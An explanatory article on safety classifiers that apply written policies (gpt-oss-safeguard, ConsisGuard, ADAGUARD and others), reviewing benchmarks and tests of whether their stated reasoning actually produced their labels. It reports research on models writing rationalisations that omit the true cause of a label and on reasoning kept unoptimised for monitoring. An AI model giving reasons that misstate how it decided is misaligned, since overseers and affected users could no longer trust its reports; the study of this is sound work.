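OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download and run. They have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI contrasts them with ordinary safety classifiers, which have to infer the policy from thousands of examples that people have labeled according to it. When the policy changes, the developer has to retrain an ordinary classifier but only has to edit the policy text for gpt-oss-safeguard.

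OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens with instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples. Suppose a consumer group writes a policy with two rules. A termination clause is unfair if it states no grounds (T1) or if it lets the company terminate without notice (T2). For the Academia.edu clause, the model could return the label "unfair", the rule numbers T1 and T2, and a sentence explaining that the company can end the contract at any time without grounds or notice.

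The model produces two accounts of its decision. It writes its reasoning in a separate channel before it gives the label, and it includes a short rationale in the final answer. In the guide's sample output, the rationale comes after the label, which is the order the guide recommends. Because language models generate text from left to right, a rationale in this position cannot have influenced the label. It may accurately summarise the earlier reasoning, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

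Training doesn't guarantee this either. OpenAI developed the approach with an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. When it trained gpt-oss-safeguard, it did not directly optimize the reasoning. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) links this choice to keeping the reasoning useful for monitoring the model. The report also warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy, but it does not give a rate.

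### A legal demand for reasons

European law requires many companies to give reasons of roughly this kind. Under Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a hosting service that restricts a user's content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The restrictions include removing content, disabling access to it and showing it less prominently, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Online platforms must also send their statements to a public database, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

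A list of influential words would be a poor statement of reasons, because the user needs to know which rule the post broke. A rule number and a sentence about the post are much closer to what the law requires. But a statement can be clear and specific without being faithful. If a model flags a post because of the writer's dialect but cites the rule against harassment, the user might spend an appeal arguing that the post wasn't harassment, while the model continues to flag other posts in the same dialect.

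### How accurate these classifiers are

OpenAI's internal test gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got the label right under all of them. The table also shows F1 scores on two public datasets: a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022, and ToxicChat, a collection of messages people sent to a chatbot. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Right under every policy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
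|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The low figures in the first column partly reflect the strict scoring. A model that was right 86 percent of the time under each of five policies, with independent errors, would be right under all five only 47 percent of the time. The extra training helped, since both safeguard models beat the general models they came from by more than 11 points. They also did slightly better than gpt-5-thinking, a larger general model current at the time, although it beat them on ToxicChat.

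OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. Ordinary classifiers are also faster and use less computation, so in some areas OpenAI uses small ones to select the content that Safety Reasoner will examine. Part of the decision therefore happens before any model applies the policy. If the small classifier wrongly lets a post through, Safety Reasoner writes no reasoning about it.

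### Fetching rules for easily confused labels

A policy of 600 tokens cannot define a hundred types of contract provision. One solution is to store the definitions and rules separately and fetch only those that seem relevant to each text. This resembles the memory networks for contracts, except that a language model processes the fetched sentences as text, while the memory networks represent each sentence as an average of word vectors.

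Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, get their rules from a classifier's mistakes. They run a language model on labelled training texts and count how often it confuses each pair of labels. For each misclassified text, a language model describes what should have pointed to the right label. It then condenses these descriptions into one rule per pair. To classify a new text, the software fetches the ten labels most similar to it, adds the label most often confused with each, and puts the relevant rules in the prompt.

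The table shows macro F1 scores for the language model Qwen3-32B and a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier on the most detailed labels in each dataset.

| Dataset | All labels in the prompt | Fetched labels and rules | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEDGAR (contract provisions) | 57.1 | 58.9 | 78.1 |
| WOS (academic papers) | 56.6 | 57.7 | 80.4 |
| Flipkart (products) | 65.5 | 76.7 | 81.7 |

Fine-tuning wins easily when there are plenty of clean examples, by nearly 20 points on the contracts, but it does much worse when examples are scarce. With a tenth of the Flipkart training data, about three examples per category, RoBERTa scored 31.8 and the method with rules scored 70.2.

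The three researchers also reviewed 50 of the Flipkart rules and on average accepted 87.3 percent as correct and useful. Some rules may describe accidents of the data. One published example assigns a product to "Gardening Tools" instead of "Plants" if the listing describes an accessory and uses transactional language about price or shipping. Sellers ship seeds too, so the mention of shipping looks like a shortcut, much like the paragraph numbers that misled the classifier of human-rights cases. Because the rule is in plain English, a person can find and delete the shortcut.

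Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, use no labelled examples. A powerful model, GPT-5.6 Sol, works from the list of labels and a description of the task. It writes a definition and keywords for each label, along with rules for telling similar labels apart. The software ranks the labels once by similarity of meaning and once by shared keywords, then combines the two ranks:

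score = 1 / (c + rank by meaning) + λ / (c + rank by keywords)

With c = 60 and λ = 1, a label ranked second by both meaning and keywords scores 0.0323, slightly higher than the 0.0320 for a label ranked first by meaning and fourth by keywords. A small language model receives the top 15 labels with their definitions and up to five rules, and chooses a label.

How much the rules helped depended on which small model used them. On BANKING77, a set of customer questions to a bank, adding the rules to the definitions raised accuracy only from 77.1 to 77.5 percent for Qwen3.5-4B, but from 67.8 to 73.4 percent for the weaker Ministral-3-3B. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 86.0 percent when it classified the questions directly, but this cost $4.11 per thousand questions. Qwen3.5-4B cost $0.06 per thousand, plus a one-time $3.40 for the definitions and rules.

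Neither method returns a reason with the label. The fetched rules need the same deletion test as a memory network's stored reasons before a developer shows them to users as the explanation. The rules barely changed Qwen3.5-4B's overall accuracy, so many of its labels would probably have been the same without them, although gains on some texts can offset losses on others.

### When the reasoning is wrong or contradicts the label

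A model's written reasons can fail in three ways. The reasoning can misapply the policy, for example by citing a rule about arbitration for a termination clause. The label may not follow from the reasoning, as when the reasoning says that a termination clause states no grounds but the label is "fair". The reasoning can also apply the policy correctly and agree with the label without having produced it. A reader with the policy can notice a misapplied rule or a contradictory label, but cannot tell from the text alone whether the reasoning produced the label.

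Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, measure the two problems that a reader could notice. Their model decides whether messages to and from chatbots are harmful. They use another language model as a judge to give each decision two scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Policy grounding, G, measures how well the reasoning applies the policy, and decision entailment, E, measures how well the label follows from the reasoning. The overall consistency score is

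S = λG + (1 − λ)E

where λ sets the weight of policy grounding. If λ is 0.5, reasoning that applies the policy well (G = 9) but ends in the opposite label (E = 1) scores 5, the same as a decision that is mediocre in both respects. The separate scores are therefore more informative than the total.

To create training data, Wang and colleagues gave a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, a policy with 25 categories of risk, a message and the correct label, and had it write the reasoning. They kept only examples with high consistency scores and trained a smaller model to produce the reasoning and the label. The weakness of this method is that DeepSeek-R1 had been given the label, so its reasoning was a justification for that label, like the output of the text generator in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. The smaller model learns to write such justifications before its own labels, but it could also learn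 to recognise harmful messages directly and write reasoning to match.

Wang and colleagues are aware of this risk, so they added a second stage of training that acts inside the model. They identified the attention heads that matter most for writing the reasoning and those that matter most for choosing the label, and summarised the activity of each group as a vector, v_R and v_Y. An extra loss pulls these vectors towards reference values, marked with asterisks, from examples with high consistency scores:

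L = ‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖²

The last term, with weight η, is meant to preserve the relationship between reasoning and deciding, but it only makes the two vectors resemble those from consistent examples. The vectors could do this even if the label didn't depend on the reasoning.

The 7-billion-parameter version of ConsisGuard had an average F1 score of 81.58 percent on five sets of user messages, compared with 80.82 for GuardReasoner, the best earlier system in the comparison. On chatbot responses, the scores were 81.65 and 81.22. These gains are small. Training raised the model's own score on user messages much more, from 69.94 to 81.58.

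It is harder to tell how much consistency improved. The second stage of training raised the score on user messages from 9.11 to 9.39, but the published tables give two scores for the same untrained model, 8.02 and 8.39, which differ by more than that gain. Another training method, which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers, reached a higher consistency score than ConsisGuard (9.65 against 9.36) but a lower F1 score (80.69 against 81.58). Wang and colleagues also used the judge's scores to select the training examples, so training may partly have taught the model to write what the judge scores highly. They acknowledge that the scores may reflect the judge's biases and recommend broader checks by people and by several judges.

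ConsisGuard also may not be applying a written policy when it classifies. Wang and colleagues describe the policy as part of the input, but the prompt they print for this step doesn't list the risk categories the model is told to follow. If that prompt is complete, the model has to rely on what it learned about the categories in training, and a developer couldn't change the policy by editing its text.

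### Whether writing the reasoning changes the label

One way to test whether a model's reasoning matters is to have it classify the same text without reasoning. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into training. Its model receives a list of policies with each text and gives a verdict for each policy. It can reason about every policy, none, or only those it predicts will be difficult.

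During training, whenever the model chose to reason, the software also had it judge the same text and policy without reasoning. The reward for the verdict then depended on both results:

- **Reasoning corrected a wrong verdict:** 1.5
- **Both verdicts were right:** 1.0 for a difficult case and 0.8 for an easy one
- **Both verdicts were wrong:** −0.75
- **Reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one:** −1.25

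A language model also rated the quality of the reasoning, and its rating adjusted these values. But a high rating could not reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict or raise the reward for reasoning that wasn't needed.

By the end of training, when the larger of two test models used reasoning, the reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23 percent of cases and made a correct verdict wrong in about 17 percent. Since there are only two possible verdicts, it changed the verdict in about 40 percent of these cases. Some of the changes may be random, because a model can give different answers when it runs twice on the same input. In the other 60 percent, the model reached the same verdict without reasoning. The reasoning may still have contributed to those verdicts, just as either of two redundant cues can support a label, but it wasn't necessary.

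This comparison tests whether writing some reasoning affects the verdict, not whether the stated reason does. A model could use the extra steps to reach a better verdict while citing the wrong rule.

The model's F1 score on policies it had not seen in training was 86.6 percent without reasoning and 88.2 percent with it. When the model reasoned only about the policies it predicted to be difficult, the score was also 88.2 percent, and the average output across all tests fell from 1,069 to 669 tokens. The new policies came from the same synthetic process as the training policies, so policies written by real companies may be harder.

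More reasoning does not always improve classification. Kazemi Rad and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which had an average F1 score of 90.5 percent over six tests at its lowest reasoning setting and 82.0 percent at its highest, where it wrote eight times as much. The longer reasoning may have led the model to wrong labels, or some outputs may have become too long to end in a usable label.

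### Testing explanations in a model's own words

Researchers were already testing free-text explanations before these classifiers appeared. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) cites a study by Turpin and colleagues (2023) as an influential example. They added biasing features to prompts, such as arranging the worked examples so that the correct option was always the first. They found that the models' reasoning could leave out the feature that had influenced the answer and rationalise wrong answers. An engineer could run a similar test on a contract policy by using the same company name in every example of an unfair clause. If adding that name to a fair clause changes the label and the reasoning doesn't mention the name, the reasoning is unfaithful.

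Andreas Madsen and colleagues (2024) checked whether models' explanations agreed with their later behaviour. In a counterfactual check, the model edits the text so that its label should change, then classifies the edited text in a new session. In a redaction check, it blacks out the words that matter to its label, then classifies what is left. If the label stays the same in either case, the model's explanation was wrong or incomplete. Faithfulness varied with the type of explanation, the model and the task.

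The counterfactual check suits the Academia.edu clause better, because the model can add grounds for termination and a notice period, while a redaction can only remove words. But a model can pass the check by rewriting the whole clause, and the reader then learns little about why the original was unfair.

Patil's own study tests whether explanations mention words that predict the label. DeepSeek-R1 classified more than 100,000 texts and explained its classifications. A simple word-counting classifier trained on the same task then identified up to five words in each text that supported a label and up to five that counted against it. The table shows the average share of these words that appeared in the explanations.

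| Dataset | Supporting words, right label | Supporting words, wrong label | Opposing words, right label | Opposing words, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology (types of entity) | 0.515 | 0.302 | 0.120 | 0.211 |
| AG News (topics) | 0.534 | 0.472 | 0.154 | 0.247 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.277 | 0.212 | 0.130 | 0.198 |

When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more supporting words and fewer opposing ones. Patil takes this as evidence that the explanations are related to the evidence in the text and not just made up afterwards. But part of the pattern may result from how the study defines these words. According to the detailed description of the method, a word supports or opposes the label chosen by the simple classifier, which can differ from DeepSeek-R1's. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 wrongly calls a favourable review negative and cites the word "boring", while the simple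 classifier correctly calls it positive. "Boring" then counts as an opposing word, although it supports DeepSeek-R1's label.

The study also includes a small deletion test, which gives better evidence of what DeepSeek-R1 used. On AG News, accuracy was 84.8 percent after deleting the supporting words and 85.4 percent after deleting random words, and only about 7 percent of the labels differed between the two. Other words in the articles may have supported the same labels, but an explanation can mention a predictive word without the label depending on it. Patil accepts that overlap with a simple classifier does not measure faithfulness to DeepSeek-R1's own decision process.

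### Changing one rule of the policy

With a written policy, an engineer can also test the classifier by changing one rule, leaving the text alone, and checking whether the label changes when it should. This avoids the damaged sentences that make deletion tests on the input hard to interpret, because a policy with one rule removed is still a normal policy.

For the Academia.edu clause, the engineer has to remember that either of the consumer group's rules is enough to make it unfair:

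| Change | Correct label | Rules the model should cite |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unfair | T1 (no grounds) and T2 (no notice) |
| Delete T1 | Unfair | T2 |
| Delete T1 and T2 | Fair | None |
| Reword both rules, keeping their meaning | Unfair | T1 and T2 |
| Add grounds for termination to the clause | Unfair | T2 |

If the model still labels the clause unfair after the engineer deletes both rules, it is applying a standard of unfairness from outside the policy. If it still gives missing grounds as its reason after the engineer deletes only T1, the label is correct but the stated reason is no longer in the policy.

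*LPG* (2026) reports this kind of test on three models that check content for safety. For each unsafe text, the researchers deleted only the rules it broke, so the correct label became "safe". DynaGuard-8B was trained specifically to apply policies that users write. The table shows percentages.

| Model | F1 with the full policy | Changed to "safe" after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9 | 64 |
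| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 55.1 | 82 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6 | 36 |

DynaGuard-8B and the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B have almost the same F1 score with the full policy, so an ordinary test would hardly distinguish them. But after the relevant rule was removed, DynaGuard-8B usually kept the label "unsafe", while Qwen3-4B changed its label much more often. DynaGuard-8B may have learned in training which content is typically unsafe and labeled it that way regardless of the policy. Some of the remaining rules may also have covered the same text, in which case "unsafe" was still correct, but this would not explain the difference between the models.

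The figure for Qwen3-4B without reasoning is harder to interpret. The model's low F1 score suggests that it missed many violations even with the full policy. A model that labels nearly everything safe would score well if the researchers counted every text labelled safe after the deletion. The test is fair only if they counted just the texts that the model had first labelled unsafe.

A model should also keep its label when a change to the policy doesn't alter its meaning. *LPG* tests a simple case of this by shuffling the order of the rules. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 74.2 percent, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B with reasoning hardly changed (77.3 to 77.7 percent).

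*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes a more careful control, which rewords the policy and subtracts the random variation between identical runs:

excess flips = share of labels changed by rewording − share changed by running again

If an identical rerun changes 2 percent of the labels and rewording the policy changes 6 percent, the rewording adds 4 percentage points. Deleting a rule that matters should have a much larger effect. If deleting the rule changes only slightly more labels than rewording does, the model isn't responding much to what the rule means.

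*SingGuard* (2026) also warns that putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will adapt to it, because models learn to associate certain content with fixed safety labels. To address this, it trains the model on the same text under different policies, with a label that changes when the policy does. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests models that check images and concludes that they often recognise risky content without reliably following a changed policy.

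The wording of the labels may be part of the problem. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) suggests that safety training gives the words "safe" and "unsafe" such strong associations that a new policy can hardly overcome them. It predicts that models will follow the policy more closely if the labels are neutral, such as 1 and 2. An engineer could easily test this on the contract rules by replacing "fair" and "unfair" with two arbitrary symbols.

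Complicated policies are harder still. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five models designed for adjustable policies, and found all of them far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or the policy defined a new concept. Contracts involve both difficulties, since a policy might excuse missing notice if the user has committed fraud, and would have to define what counts as stating grounds. Checking each rule separately improved the results and would also make it easier to see which rule the model had misapplied.

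A model that passes all of these tests responds to the policy, but its written reasoning may still not be what led it from the policy to the label. With a downloadable model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, an engineer can test this by stopping the model before it gives the label and editing its reasoning. For this test, the policy should contain only the rule about grounds, so that missing notice can't support the same label. The engineer would change "the clause states no grounds" to "the clause states valid grounds", adjust the sentences that depend on it, and let the model continue. If the label changes to "fair", the model was using its written reasoning. If the label is still "unfair", the model may have detected the false statement and gone back to the clause, or it may never have needed the reasoning. Repeating the test with an edit that keeps the meaning, and with clauses that are harder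 for the model to classify, would help to distinguish these possibilities.
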